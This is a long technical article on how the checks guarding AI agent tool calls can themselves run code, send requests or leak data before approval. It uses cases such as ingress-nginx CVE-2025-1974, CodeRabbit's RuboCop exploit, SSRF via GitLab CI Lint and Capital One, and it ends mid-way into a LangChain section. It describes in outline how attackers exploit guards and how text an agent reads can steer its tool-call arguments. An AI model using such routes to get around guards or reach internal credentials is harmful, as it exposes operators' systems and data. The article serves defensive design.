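# Side Effects in the Checks That Guard AI Agent Actions

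## Checks, side effects and the moment of approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next one. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command, fetch a page, edit a file or use a service. Ordinary software carries out the request, but often inspects it first, for example by parsing the file the agent wants to load, finding out where a link leads, or running a deployment tool in preview mode. Some of these inspections themselves run code, send requests or change stored data before anyone has approved the agent's action.

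Many agents use tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A separate program, the MCP server, offers a list of tools, and the agent calls them by name. The draft specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person selecting them. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

### Propose, check, approve, act

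However a vendor arranges the details, a guarded tool call goes through four steps:

1. **Propose.** The model writes the tool call.
2. **Check.** Guard code examines the call and returns a verdict on whether it may go ahead.
3. **Approve.** A person, a rule or another model decides, usually leaning on the verdict.
4. **Act.** The tool runs.

The decision in step 3 controls step 4 but cannot affect step 2, which has already finished. If the check sent a message, a later refusal does not recall it.

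Anthropic's permission system for its Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, is a fairly elaborate current example. Each requested call passes through hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the active permission mode, allow rules and finally a callback that the developer supplies. In one mode, a classifier model reviews actions such as shell commands before they run. A rule mostly just compares the call with a pattern, but a hook runs the developer's own code. Anthropic suggests using hooks to block dangerous commands, but also to inject credentials and send notifications. Because hooks run first, a call can set off a hook's side effects even if a deny rule then refuses it.

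In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) write that the runtime usually checks or approves a request, executes it directly against the underlying system, and loads the result into the agent's memory. Their alternative holds outward-facing actions in an outbox until the whole task has passed validation. They say an external effect *commits* when it goes out to a service, a user, a network endpoint or an API (a programming interface to another system). By that definition, a check that contacts a server commits an effect before it returns a verdict. Cordon intercepts tool calls, so a request sent by the validating code itself would presumably bypass the outbox unless somebody had routed it there.

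### What makes a check pure

On paper a check is a function. It takes an action *a* and the current state *s* of the system (files, settings, databases) and returns a verdict *v*, say "allow", "deny" or "ask a person":

*c*(*a*, *s*) = *v*

Running code does more than this notation admits. A program can leave the state different from how it found it, and it can send things out of the machine. A fuller description of the same check therefore has three outputs:

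run(*c*, *a*, *s*) = (*v*, *s*′, *m*)

Here *s*′ is the state after the check runs and *m* is everything the check sent out. The check is *pure* if *s*′ = *s* and *m* is empty for every action and state, and *v* depends only on inputs that the check declares. Anything a check does besides returning *v* is a *side effect*.

The definition must hold for every input, so a validator that behaves well on a thousand ordinary files but executes code from the next one is not pure. The condition about declared inputs rules out a check whose result depends on the clock or an undeclared environment variable. The definition alone doesn't give engineers requirements they can test and enforce, but it is enough to classify cases.

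Taken literally, the rule is also rather strict, because a check that writes a line to its own audit log changes stored state and so fails. Few people would object to the log line, but it should still count as a side effect, because the log can end up holding a copy of any secret in the request.

### Five kinds of side effect, and which of them one can undo

The kinds below overlap. A DNS lookup, which turns a host name into a network address, is itself a request and discloses that name. It has its own row because programmers seldom think of it as sending anything.

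| Side effect | How a check comes to cause it | Can one undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | A linter, a program that inspects code for faults, loads a project's configuration file, and the file is itself a program | Only if the code stayed inside an isolated copy that one can throw away |
| Sending a request | A link checker asks a web server about a page | No; a second request can sometimes offset the first |
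| Making a DNS lookup | A filter resolves a host name to see whether it points inside the company network | No |
| Changing stored state | A preview run leaves behind a lock, a cache entry or a record | Locally, given a snapshot; on someone else's system, only with their cooperation |
| Disclosing data to a third party | A checker uploads a file to an outside scanning service | No |

The last column depends on who controls the thing that changed. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for agent runtimes, defines a side effect as reversible if the runtime can restore the object from a recent snapshot without coordinating with anyone outside. A file write that the runtime still holds in memory is reversible, and so is a message in a queue that the operator controls, even though it has travelled over a network. Sending an email is not reversible, nor is deleting a file from a remote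 store that the runtime does not control.

*Compensation*, in which a second operation offsets the first, is a middle ground between reversible and irreversible effects. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a holiday booking as an example. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel booking can be cancelled for a fee, and the confirmation email is irreversible. The system lets the reservations go through immediately, cancels them if the plan fails, and holds the email until everything else has settled. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid sends, it released all the valid ones and blocked the rest. The guarantee assumes that every call with an effect passes through the system's adapters and that somebody has classified each effect correctly. Guard code that opens its own network connection breaks the first assumption.

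Compensation also undoes less than the word suggests. The hotel saw the booking before the cancellation arrived, and Mohammadi and colleagues accept this because they cannot modify the services they work with. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) gives a starker example, in which deleting a record cannot retract a message that has already reached someone. Most external effects of checks are of this sort, because they tell somebody something. Restoring a snapshot afterwards may even mislead, because the machine looks untouched while the outside party keeps what it received.

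Many agent designs lack even local undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory and state, found that 27 of 435 works expose any rollback mechanism. The survey covers research on persistent agents, so the share among commercial products could be quite different.

### Safe requests on the web

HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers, has long had a convention meant to let software read from a server without changing anything on it. Each request has a method. GET fetches a page, HEAD does the same but leaves out the content, POST submits data for processing and DELETE removes something. *RFC 9110*, the HTTP standard of June 2022, defines GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE as *safe*. Their meaning is "essentially read-only", and the client neither asks for nor expects any change of state on the server. The distinction exists so that crawlers that index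 the web, and browsers that prefetch pages before the user asks for them, can follow links "without fear of causing harm", which is possible only if following a link changes nothing.

This definition assigns responsibility but does not guarantee what a server will do. A server may still act on a GET request, and the client is not to blame because it did not ask for the action. The standard's own examples are a server adding to its access log and a click on an advertisement that charges the advertiser. A safe request is therefore not a pure check, because it sends something off the machine and usually changes the server's state by at least a log entry. If a link such as "page?do=delete" really deletes something, the site's owner must disable that action for safe methods.

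In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing partly by loading pages in advance. Two days later, Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that users of Basecamp and Backpack, two web applications from 37signals, were complaining of deleted accounts. 37signals traced the deletions to Web Accelerator, which was following links that performed them. Jason Fried, the company's president, said it blocked the program within 30 minutes of working out the cause. The programmer Mike Rumble could not stay signed in to his webmail, and blamed the accelerator for following the sign-out link every time he signed in.

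Google had built in a precaution. Marissa Mayer, then the company's director of consumer web products, explained that the program skipped links with a question mark because Google assumed that links that perform functions like deletion usually contain one. When told about 37signals, she acknowledged that the assumption might be wrong. Fried conceded that deletion should use a button rather than a link, but he thought Google had to account for the many sites that don't follow the standard.

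The detail most relevant to guard code is that prefetching bypassed even the JavaScript prompt that asked users to confirm a deletion, as the web developer Simon Willison pointed out the same day in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (2005). That prompt was the approval step, and it ran only when a person clicked the link. The accelerator requested the link's address without clicking, so the server deleted the account without the approval step.

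Willison at first sided with the site owners. The older HTTP standard said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" take an action, and in standards that phrase allows carefully considered exceptions. A discussion with readers changed his mind, since a malicious page could trigger the same links through any logged-in user's browser. He concluded that the wording excused only people who had considered such attacks, and prefetchers, before building a dangerous link. That seems right about who is to blame, but it is little help to someone writing a link checker, who cannot tell from outside whether a server follows the convention.

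Agent tools have a similar convention. An MCP server can label a tool with `readOnlyHint`, and Model Context Protocol (2026) says a client might respond by, for example, skipping the confirmation dialog. The project acknowledges that nobody enforces the label. A server can mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so clients must not rely on labels from servers they do not trust. A tool with no label counts as one that may modify its environment, including destructively. Even an accurate read-only label does not establish that a tool is pure, because it covers only whether the tool modifies its environment. A separate label, `openWorldHint`, covers whether the tool interacts with outside parties, and a tool that fetches web pages could accurately carry both.

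### A worked example: the link that nobody opened

Suppose an agent is sorting a company's email and finds a message about an unpaid invoice, with a link to a document at files.supplier.example. Company policy allows agents to open only PDF documents on public servers.

The agent *proposes* to open the link. The guard code *checks* it by first looking up the host name, which gives a public address and so passes. The code then sends a HEAD request, which returns the page's headers, including the content type, but not the content itself. The headers show that the link leads to a program download, so the verdict is "deny". At the *approve* step, a rule applies the verdict and blocks the action. The *act* step never happens, and the company's log shows a blocked attempt.

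By the time of the refusal, the following has already happened:

- The company's DNS resolver has received the host name. Unless it had a recent answer stored, it has passed the query on, and the operator of the supplier's name server can see that someone looked the name up.
- The web server has received a request. Its operator can read the time, the network address the request came from and the full address of the link, including any code in it that identifies this particular recipient.
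- Any private text that the agent had put into the link is now on that server too. RFC Editor warns against sensitive data in web addresses for this reason, since many servers and intermediaries log or display them where third parties might look.
- If the site's owner ignored the convention on safe methods, the request may have used up a single-use link or confirmed a subscription.

The refusal stopped the download, but if the host name had pointed to a machine inside the company, the checker's own request could have reached a system closed to outsiders. This fault is known as server-side request forgery (SSRF).

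### A check can judge correctly and still do harm

The link checker in the example got the answer right, so its problem is separate from the more familiar one of a check that returns the wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues describe a case of a wrong verdict. An agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, and prepares to post to the team's Slack channel. Each call looks reasonable on its own, so a guard that sees one call at a time approves them all, and the key can leak in the summary. In their tests on 45 risky workflows, stand-ins they built for existing defences caught 14 violations before the effects became permanent, and Cordon caught all 45. More context prevents failures like these, but it doesn't help with the link checker, which sends the same two queries however well it judges the answers.

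Reducing one of these two problems can also make the other worse. Chen and colleagues state formally that a mechanism cannot reliably separate a safe course of events from a harmful one if both look identical to it. A guard can learn more by fetching the page, loading the configuration or trying the command, but each of these can cause a side effect even as it improves the verdict. A pure check avoids side effects but has less information to judge by. A guard that only compared the host name with a stored list would have sent nothing to the supplier's server, but it could not have told a PDF from a program.

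The accuracy a designer loses by keeping a check free of side effects varies greatly. A limit on file size can be enforced with no loss, because the file is already there to measure. But it is nearly impossible to find out where a shortened link leads without sending a request, because the destination is stored on someone else's server.

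## Validators and linters that run the code they inspect

A validator tests whether a file is well formed. Many validators and linters execute part of what they inspect, though most people would say they only read it. Whoever wrote the inspected file then decides what runs.

One reason validators and linters run the code they inspect is *configuration as code*. Some tools take their settings from a file written in a programming language, and the only general way to learn the settings is to run the file. Python developers long described their projects in a script called setup.py. According to the documentation for setuptools, the tool behind these scripts, the scripts "allow for arbitrary execution".

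A settings file that contains only data can also cause code to run, because it can name a plugin for the tool to load. Linters accept plugins so that teams can add their own rules, and the plugin is often in the same project as the code being inspected.

Other validators start the real program in a test mode. This is sensible because a separate parser might accept a file that the program rejects. But a test mode is ordinary start-up code that stops early, and the program's developers decide how much it does before stopping.

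### A test that dropped live connections

nginx, a widely used web server, has such a mode. In nginx's *Command-line parameters*, the developers describe it as checking the syntax of the configuration and then trying to open the files that the configuration mentions. According to the manual page that Arch Linux distributes, this includes binding to the network addresses on which the server is supposed to listen. That goes beyond parsing, but it is usually harmless, because the running server already holds the port and the attempt quietly fails.

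In 2017, nginx's configuration test caused lost requests on a system that ran the test whenever it reloaded its configuration. Laverse reported the problem in *nginx configuration test is breaking connections from the running instance*. The servers used an option that lets several processes share one port, so the test process could open the same port as the live server. Linux then began sending the test process new connections, and cut them off when the test finished.

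Maxim Dounin, an nginx developer, fixed the fault by leaving the sharing option off during tests. The fix has a minor drawback, because the test can no longer detect a kernel that rejects the option, and that error appears only when the server starts. Dounin also cautioned that forcing a test before every reload "might not be a good idea".

Nobody had attacked the system, and the configuration was valid. The check returned the right verdict and disconnected users while doing so.

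### ingress-nginx and CVE-2025-1974

Laverse was running an nginx controller for Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Applications run in *pods*, small groups of containers, and the cluster stores passwords, keys and certificates in objects called *Secrets*. To let outside traffic reach an application, a user writes an *Ingress* object that describes the route. The Kubernetes project's own controller, ingress-nginx, turns all the Ingress objects in a cluster into a single nginx configuration.

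The shared configuration made the system fragile. According to Ingress-NGINX's *How it works*, one Ingress object with a syntax error makes the whole file invalid. nginx then cannot reload, and no new Ingress object takes effect for anybody. The developers therefore added an *admission controller*, a service that Kubernetes consults by webhook (an automatic HTTP request from one service to another) before it stores a new object. The check had four steps:

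1. Kubernetes sent the proposed Ingress object to the admission controller.
2. The admission controller added the object to the existing ones and generated a temporary nginx configuration from a template.
3. It ran nginx in test mode on that file.
4. If nginx reported an error, the admission controller refused the object. Otherwise it accepted it.

On March 24, 2025, Kubernetes and the security company Wiz disclosed that outsiders could run their own code through this sequence. The main flaw, listed as CVE-2025-1974 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, worked in combination with others. In step 2, the controller copied certain values from the object into the configuration without cleaning them properly, so a crafted value could add its own settings. In step 3, nginx read those settings, some of which can make it load and run code even in test mode. Wiz's *IngressNightmare*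 explains that attackers had fewer settings to use because nginx only tested the configuration and never applied it, but some still worked. The code ran before step 4, so a refusal could not have stopped it.

The ingress-nginx admission controller accepted requests without authentication, so anything on the pod network could send it an object directly, without submitting the object to the cluster. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* explains that exploiting faults in the generated configuration would ordinarily require permission to create Ingress objects, which is a fairly privileged action. The check removed that requirement. In many common set-ups, the post adds, the pod network is open to everything in a company's private cloud network, or even to anyone connected to the corporate network. Kubernetes asks developers of admission webhooks to declare any side effects, but they can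 declare only the effects they know about.

Kubernetes rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, reflecting both how easily an attacker could run code and what that code could reach. The admission controller ran in the same pod as the main controller and shared its privileges, which by default included reading every Secret in the cluster. An attacker who read those Secrets had a good chance of taking over the whole cluster. Wiz measured how many systems were exposed, not how many were broken into. It estimated that about 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable and found more than 6,500 clusters, some belonging to Fortune 500 companies, that exposed the admission controller to the public internet.

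Wiz reported the first flaws on December 31, 2024. During January the Kubernetes team proposed fixes for three of the five flaws, and each time Wiz found a way around the fix within four days. In February the team patched the faults that let crafted values into the configuration. It then removed nginx's test from the admission controller, which resolved CVE-2025-1974. The team released the fixes publicly in versions 1.12.1 and 1.11.5.

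### The price of removing the check

The maintainers presented this change as a tradeoff, and their explanation in the release notes, *kubernetes/ingress-nginx controller-v1.12.1*, begins with "Unfortunately". nginx still tests the configuration just before loading it, so a bad file cannot bring down the running server. But an invalid object can now enter the cluster and block every later update, the failure the admission check was meant to prevent.

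At least one user has reported the outcome that the release notes warned of. An October 2025 bug report on version 1.13.2, *nginx.ingress.kubernetes.io/proxy-cookie-path annotation faulty value breaks controller*, describes a wrong value in an annotation, a setting attached to an Ingress object. The cluster accepted the object, but nginx's test then rejected the whole configuration, and the controller could not reload. The user had expected the admission webhook to stop the value. One report cannot show how often this happens.

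The maintainers moved the test so that it runs after Kubernetes has accepted the object. nginx still does much the same work on much the same file, but now only someone with permission to create Ingress objects can submit text for it to test, whereas before an anonymous sender could. Users who make an honest mistake no longer get an immediate refusal and have to look for the error in the controller's log.

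A check that runs no code can restore some of the lost protection. The maintainers recommended turning on annotation validation, which compares each value with a pattern, and disabling the annotations that let users insert raw nginx configuration. Version 1.12.0 already had the pattern check on by default, and Wiz found that one of the flaws it had discovered did not work there. However, another flaw went through a field whose validator was too permissive, and a third used a field that is not an annotation, so the patterns did not cover it. Patterns catch only the mistakes their author anticipated, so they cannot fully replace nginx's own test, which also catches others.

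The project could have kept the early test but run it in a separate pod that held no Secrets and accepted requests only from Kubernetes itself. Wiz recommended the network restriction as a stopgap for clusters that could not upgrade. Moving the test to its own pod would have taken more engineering, partly because nginx tries to open the files that a configuration names, so the separate copy would have needed stand-ins for any certificates among them. The project had few people to do this work. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), a January statement from the project's steering and security committees, reports that one or two people had maintained the controller in their free time for several years, although about half of cloud native environments relied on it. The statement announced that all releases, including security patches, would end in March 2026, and gave "fundamental design decisions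 that exacerbate security flaws" as one reason. Wiz's *CVE-2025-1974* lists five more flaws in the controller published in February and March 2026, three of them rated 8.8.

### CodeRabbit and the linter outside the sandbox

CodeRabbit is an AI code review service. When a developer opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project), CodeRabbit analyses the change and posts a review as a comment. The review is a check because somebody normally reads it before deciding whether to merge the change.

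Besides its language models, CodeRabbit ran dozens of conventional analysis tools, including RuboCop, a linter for Ruby. CodeRabbit looked for a RuboCop configuration file anywhere in the reviewed project and passed it to the linter. This file can name extension files, which RuboCop loads and executes. This documented feature is reasonable enough on a developer's own machine, but on CodeRabbit's servers it let the author of a pull request supply both the configuration and the code that RuboCop would execute.

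Nils Amiet, a researcher at Kudelski Security, reported the problem to CodeRabbit on January 24, 2025 and published it that August. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) recounts that a free trial account was enough to run code on a production server. The linter's process had inherited the service's environment variables, the named values that a system passes to a program when it starts. These included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the address and password of a database, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. With that private key, Amiet could act as CodeRabbit on GitHub, reading and changing code in the repositories that customers had connected, including private ones.

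The title of Amiet's account puts the number of repositories at a million, a figure from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet notes in the text that this probably includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms. The GitHub app had more than 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository and sometimes all of an organisation's. The million is therefore better read as the number of repositories the service covered than as the number that one key could access, though the exposed credentials also included a GitLab token. Amiet tried the key on a couple of installations, listed some of CodeRabbit's own private repositories, and stopped there to avoid disrupting the service.

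While RuboCop was executing Amiet's code, the AI reviewer posted a comment on the same pull request warning of a critical security risk. The model had judged the text of the change correctly, but it apparently had no information that its own service was running the code. A better model would not have helped, because the linter ran without waiting for the model's review.

In *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (August 2025), CodeRabbit's chief executive wrote that the company normally ran its tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and that RuboCop had been the only one outside it. By this account, staff disabled RuboCop within an hour of the report, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and had RuboCop running inside the sandbox within twelve. They also automated enforcement so that no tool can go into production outside the sandbox.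 The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. The claim in its headline, that no customer data was accessed, is firmer, but an investigation can support only the finding of no evidence.

Amiet thought it close to impossible to stop such tools from running code, because there are dozens of them and any update could open a new way in. He recommended assuming that outsiders will run code through them and leaving that code nothing worth taking, by running the tools in an isolated environment with no inherited environment variables and allowing outgoing traffic only to approved hosts.

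CodeRabbit's later design follows most of Amiet's advice. *Our security posture* (2025), which the company published that September, describes a fresh sandbox for each review. The sandbox holds one short-lived token for the repository under review and no other credentials, and it cannot reach CodeRabbit's internal network. Tools may still connect to the internet when they need to, which is looser than Amiet recommends. A hostile plugin could presumably still send out anything in its sandbox, including the code under review, but the sandbox would no longer contain credentials for anyone else's code.

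CodeRabbit may well have been among the more careful vendors. Amiet had earlier found flaws in Qodo Merge, another AI review tool, and in August 2025 he wrote that other vendors he had contacted never answered and that their products were still vulnerable.

### Rust: a check that runs build scripts

ingress-nginx and CodeRabbit were security failures, and their developers fixed them. Programming languages also have everyday checks that run project code by design.

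The `cargo check` command in Cargo, Rust's package manager, can run code from the packages it checks. A reader could easily miss this from the manual page. *cargo-check(1)* describes the command as checking a package and all its dependencies for errors, essentially by compiling them without the final step of generating machine code. But a Rust package can contain a *build script*, a program that runs before the package compiles, and *procedural macros*, which the compiler runs to produce more source code. `cargo check` runs both because the rest of the package may depend on what they produce.

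Developers of code editing tools rely on `cargo check` to run a project's build scripts. JetBrains' *Evaluating Build Scripts in the IntelliJ Rust Plugin* (2022) explains that the plugin could not learn what it needed by analysing a build script, because the script may contain arbitrary code, so "We have to compile and run it." Every time a user opened or refreshed a project, the plugin called `cargo check` with a wrapper that runs the build scripts, builds the macros and skips the rest of the package's code. rust-analyzer, which supplies code editors with error messages and completions for Rust, also uses `cargo check` by default to run build scripts.

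Rust-analyzer's *Security* states that the tool "assumes that all code is trusted" and gives a non-exhaustive list of ways a project can make it execute code. The list includes build scripts, macros, and project configuration files that replace the compiler or code formatter with any other program. After such a replacement, even a trivial command can run a stranger's code. Some coding agents have run project code merely by checking a tool's version.

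RustRover, JetBrains' editor for Rust, asks for approval before the check runs. According to JetBrains' *Project security*, the editor asks the first time a user opens a project whether to trust it, because opening it can run build scripts and macros. A user who is unsure can choose Safe Mode, which, according to *RustRover 2025.3 Help*, turns off the compiler, `cargo check`, the linter and the formatter, and leaves the project's dependencies unresolved.

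This is the right order, but it means users must decide whether to trust a project before they can see the tools' findings, which could help them decide. A sandbox would avoid this problem. A participant in *Build Security*, a thread on the Rust developers' forum, points out that Rust's security model was never meant to defend against malicious code given to the compiler, so any sandbox for builds has to lie outside the language.

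### Python: running a package to learn its name

Python's installer, pip, needs a package's name, version and dependencies before it can work out what to install. A *wheel*, a package in ready-built form, contains this metadata, but a source package may not. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, when the metadata is missing, pip first installs the build tools the project specifies, then calls the project's chosen build program to generate it. If the build program has no function for that, pip builds the entire package just to read its metadata.

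A Python project names its build program in pyproject.toml. Unlike the older setup.py, this file is plain data, so a tool can read it safely. Acting on it is unsafe because pip runs the program named in the file. pip builds in what its documentation calls an isolated environment, which keeps the build tools' versions separate from the user's own packages but does not restrict what hostile code can do.

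This matters most for tools that people run out of caution, such as pip-audit, which looks for known vulnerabilities in a project's dependencies. The security company Trail of Bits helps maintain it with support from Google. Given a list of required packages, pip-audit may first have to resolve their dependencies, with the consequences just described. Its maintainers warn on PyPI's *pip-audit* page, "If you wouldn't pip install it, you should not pip audit it." They say auditing such a list is functionally equivalent to installing it.

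When used on its own, the tool's `--dry-run` option skips the audit, which is a lookup in a vulnerability database, but still collects the dependencies, which is the step that can run code. In *Python packaging*, the blogger zahlman likewise advises readers never to use pip itself to download or dry-run an untrusted source package, and to get it from the Python Package Index's website or API instead.

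pip-audit's users can avoid most of this by giving it better input. If the list fixes an exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, pip-audit can skip the resolution. With a cryptographic hash for each package as well, it can run without using pip for resolution at all. The check then needs much less from the packages themselves, because somebody has already done the resolving and written down the result.

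### Execution and privilege

In all these cases, the damage depends on whether the check executes its input and with what privileges. A check that executes nothing can still do harm, as GitLab's CI Lint did by sending requests, but it does not let a file's author run code with the check's privileges.

Execution is the harder of the two factors to rule out. The nginx behaviour that Wiz used was undocumented, the rust-analyzer developers do not guarantee that their list is complete, and CodeRabbit ran dozens of tools that other people kept changing. To be sure that a linter only reads code and never runs it, an engineer has to understand the whole linter, its plugins and every program it calls, and check them again after each update.

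Privilege is easier to control because the operator can set it from outside, without understanding the tool. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1974* (2025) lists the ingress-nginx flaw under CWE-653, the category for poor isolation between parts of a system, and CodeRabbit's flaw would fit there as well. In both systems, the check inherited credentials that a neighbouring component needed but the check did not. A validator can test one Ingress object without access to every Secret in a cluster, and a linter can check Ruby code without a key to other people's repositories.

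Kubernetes fixed its problem by no longer executing the input before approval, which meant losing an early warning that users valued. CodeRabbit kept executing the input but removed the credentials, so its customers still get RuboCop's findings, including those from plugins. CodeRabbit's approach is usually the only practical one for a tool that is only useful if it runs project code. It also takes deliberate effort, because an unconfined program runs with the privileges of whoever started it. When a developer runs `cargo check` on an ordinary laptop, the build script of any dependency can read whatever the developer can read.

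## Checks that can be made to send requests to internal servers

A check that sends a request to an address chosen by an outsider can let that outsider use its privileges, even if it runs none of the outsider's code. The link checker in the worked example contacted a public website, but the consequences can be much worse when the address belongs to a machine inside the company.

### What a request from the inside can reach

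Most companies keep databases, administration pages and other internal services on a private network. A firewall blocks connections from outside, and partly for that reason many of these services require no password. Some machines need connections to both sides, such as a web server that takes requests from the public and queries an internal database. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider who cannot connect to an internal service gives its address to one of these machines, which then connects to the service.

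MDN's web developer reference page *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* describes an application that fetches an image from whatever address the user supplies. If the application's server can reach the company's intranet, a user can supply an intranet address and read what comes back. OWASP (2024), a web security nonprofit, adds that many servers run services for their own use that accept any connection from the same machine, often without a login. A forged request comes from that machine, so these services accept it.

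Credentials matter as much as network position, especially in the cloud. A program on a rented server needs credentials to open the company's stored files, but storing a password in its code would be risky. Cloud providers therefore run a *metadata service*, which a program can reach only from the rented server. The program requests temporary credentials from this service and receives them with whatever permissions the company has assigned to that server.

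In the original design at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a plain web request was enough to get the credentials, because only a program on the server could send one. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) gets around this protection by letting an outsider choose the address to which the server sends a request. Once outsiders have the credentials, they can often use them from their own computers.

All this requires that the outsider see the response. In *blind* SSRF, the server sends the request but doesn't return the response to the outsider, who therefore can't read credentials this way. The outsider may still learn something, such as whether a machine exists at a given internal address, from how long the server takes or which error it reports. The request itself can also do harm if the internal service doesn't follow the convention on safe methods and acts on a simple GET.

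OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) reports a relatively low average incidence of 2.72% for SSRF in its test data, but rates both the ease of exploiting the flaw and the likely damage above average. OWASP gave SSRF its own place in its list of the ten main web risks because it came first in a survey of practitioners. Include Security, a security-testing firm, describes SSRF in *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) as a frequent way for attackers to get one level deeper into a network and eventually run code there.

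### Why checks are exposed to it

A check runs on input that has not yet been approved, so it receives every address, including the ones it will reject. Code that runs after approval receives only the addresses that passed.

Some checks need network access to work properly. If a file refers to other files by web address, a validator must fetch them to check the whole file. A function that tests a webhook by sending it a trial message also needs the network.

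Developers also tend to guard checks less carefully than the actions being checked, perhaps because validation sounds harmless. In ingress-nginx, for example, a sender needed permission to create an Ingress object but not to have one checked. Other checks must run before login because they are part of deciding who may log in.

An AI agent makes the origin of an address harder to judge. In *MCP Security Considerations*, an individual proposal from June 2026 and not an adopted standard, Mohiuddin writes that the values in a tool call come from a model's reasoning, and that text the model has read can influence this reasoning. He concludes that MCP servers must treat all such values as untrusted. Guard code in front of those servers has the same problem, because the sender of an email may have chosen the link that an agent is trying to open.

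### GitLab's CI Lint

GitLab is a platform for hosting code and running *pipelines*, automatic sequences of steps that build, test and release a program. Developers describe a pipeline in a file, and GitLab's CI Lint API tests whether the file is valid. The API can also simulate the pipeline, according to *CISA warns of five-year-old GitLab flaw exploited in attacks* (Gatlan, 2026). Pipeline files can include other files by web address, so a linter may need to send requests to fetch them.

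On December 6, 2021, GitLab released a fix for a flaw through which "Unauthorized external users could perform Server Side Requests via the CI Lint API" (Shambhuni, 2021, *GitLab Security Release*). The flaw, CVE-2021-39935, affected every version from 10.5 onward, so it had existed for more than three years. The announcement gives no further technical detail.

In the entry's heading, GitLab wrote that outsiders who are not developers should not be able to use the CI Lint API when an administrator has limited user registration. An organisation that limits registration presumably wants to keep strangers out, but its linter still accepted their files. The heading suggests that GitLab fixed the flaw by restricting who could call the linter, and left the linter able to send requests. Kubernetes made a similar choice with nginx's configuration test.

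GitLab scored the flaw 6.8 out of 10, or medium, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, according to GCVE's *CVE-2021-39935* (2021), a public vulnerability record. Both assumed that an attacker needs no account and no help from a user, and that the main danger is the exposure of confidential data. But GitLab thought the attack would be difficult to carry out, and the government's analysts thought it would be easy.

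CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on February 3, 2026, more than four years after the fix, "based on evidence of active exploitation". Federal agencies had until February 24 to deal with it, according to NIST, the standards agency that runs the national database. CISA did not name any victims or describe what the attackers obtained, so the listing shows only that somebody used the flaw successfully. GitLab had patched its own hosted service by the day of the announcement, but many organisations run their own copies of the software and must update them themselves. *U.S. CISA adds Dell RecoverPoint and GitLab flaws* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA listed a second GitLab SSRF flaw from 2021 later that month.

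### Capital One and the firewall's credentials

The best-known SSRF attack is the 2019 theft of customer data from the American bank Capital One. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, scanned millions of internet addresses belonging to AWS customers for weaknesses. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling on the sentence, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. The Capital One data included personal information about 98 million Americans. The court put the total damage at $40 million or more.

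Thompson got in through web application firewalls. Such a firewall inspects each request sent to a website and blocks those that look like attacks, so it is itself a guard. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) charged that Thompson looked for servers whose misconfigured firewalls let commands from outside reach the server, and then used such commands to obtain credentials.

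Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, reports that the bank's firewall relayed a request to the AWS metadata service, which returned credentials. According to TechTarget's report on the criminal complaint, the credentials belonged to an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF stands for web application firewall). The account could list and read all the files in the bank's storage, including people's credit card applications, which a program that inspects web traffic has no obvious need to read.

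According to public accounts, the error at Capital One was in how the firewall relayed traffic. The accounts do not suggest that its inspection of requests sent anything, so this is not a clear example of a check with a side effect. It does show that an outsider can exploit a guard's access, because the outsider got in through the firewall's position on the network and used its permissions to take the data. Like CodeRabbit's linter, the firewall had access that its job did not require.

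Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, also noted that the firewall came with detection rules for about a dozen kinds of attack, but none for SSRF.

Amazon and its critics disagreed about who was responsible. AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote in an August 2019 letter that SSRF "was not the primary factor", though AWS believed the intruder had used it (quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services In Capital One Breach*). He blamed the firewall's configuration and permissions that were probably broader than Capital One had intended. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren replied that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness, and that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a statement from Wyden's office, they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The bank's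 regulator fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud, and for being slow to correct the problems (OCC, 2020).

Amazon was right that narrower permissions would have prevented most of the loss. But a small relaying error becomes serious when a metadata service returns credentials to any plain request. Johnson had suggested that AWS require extra identifying information in each request, as Google already did, while acknowledging that this could break older software. Wiz's *Capital One incident March 2019* records that AWS later added a hardened version of the service, IMDSv2. A program using it must first get a session token with a special kind of request, then include the token in each later request. An attacker who can only make a component fetch an address usually cannot complete these steps.

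### LangChain: a fix with a gap in it

LangChain is a popular framework for building AI agents. In 2026 its developers disclosed two related flaws in how it counted *tokens*, the small units into which a model divides its input. Providers charge by the token and limit how many a model accepts, so applications often count them in advance.

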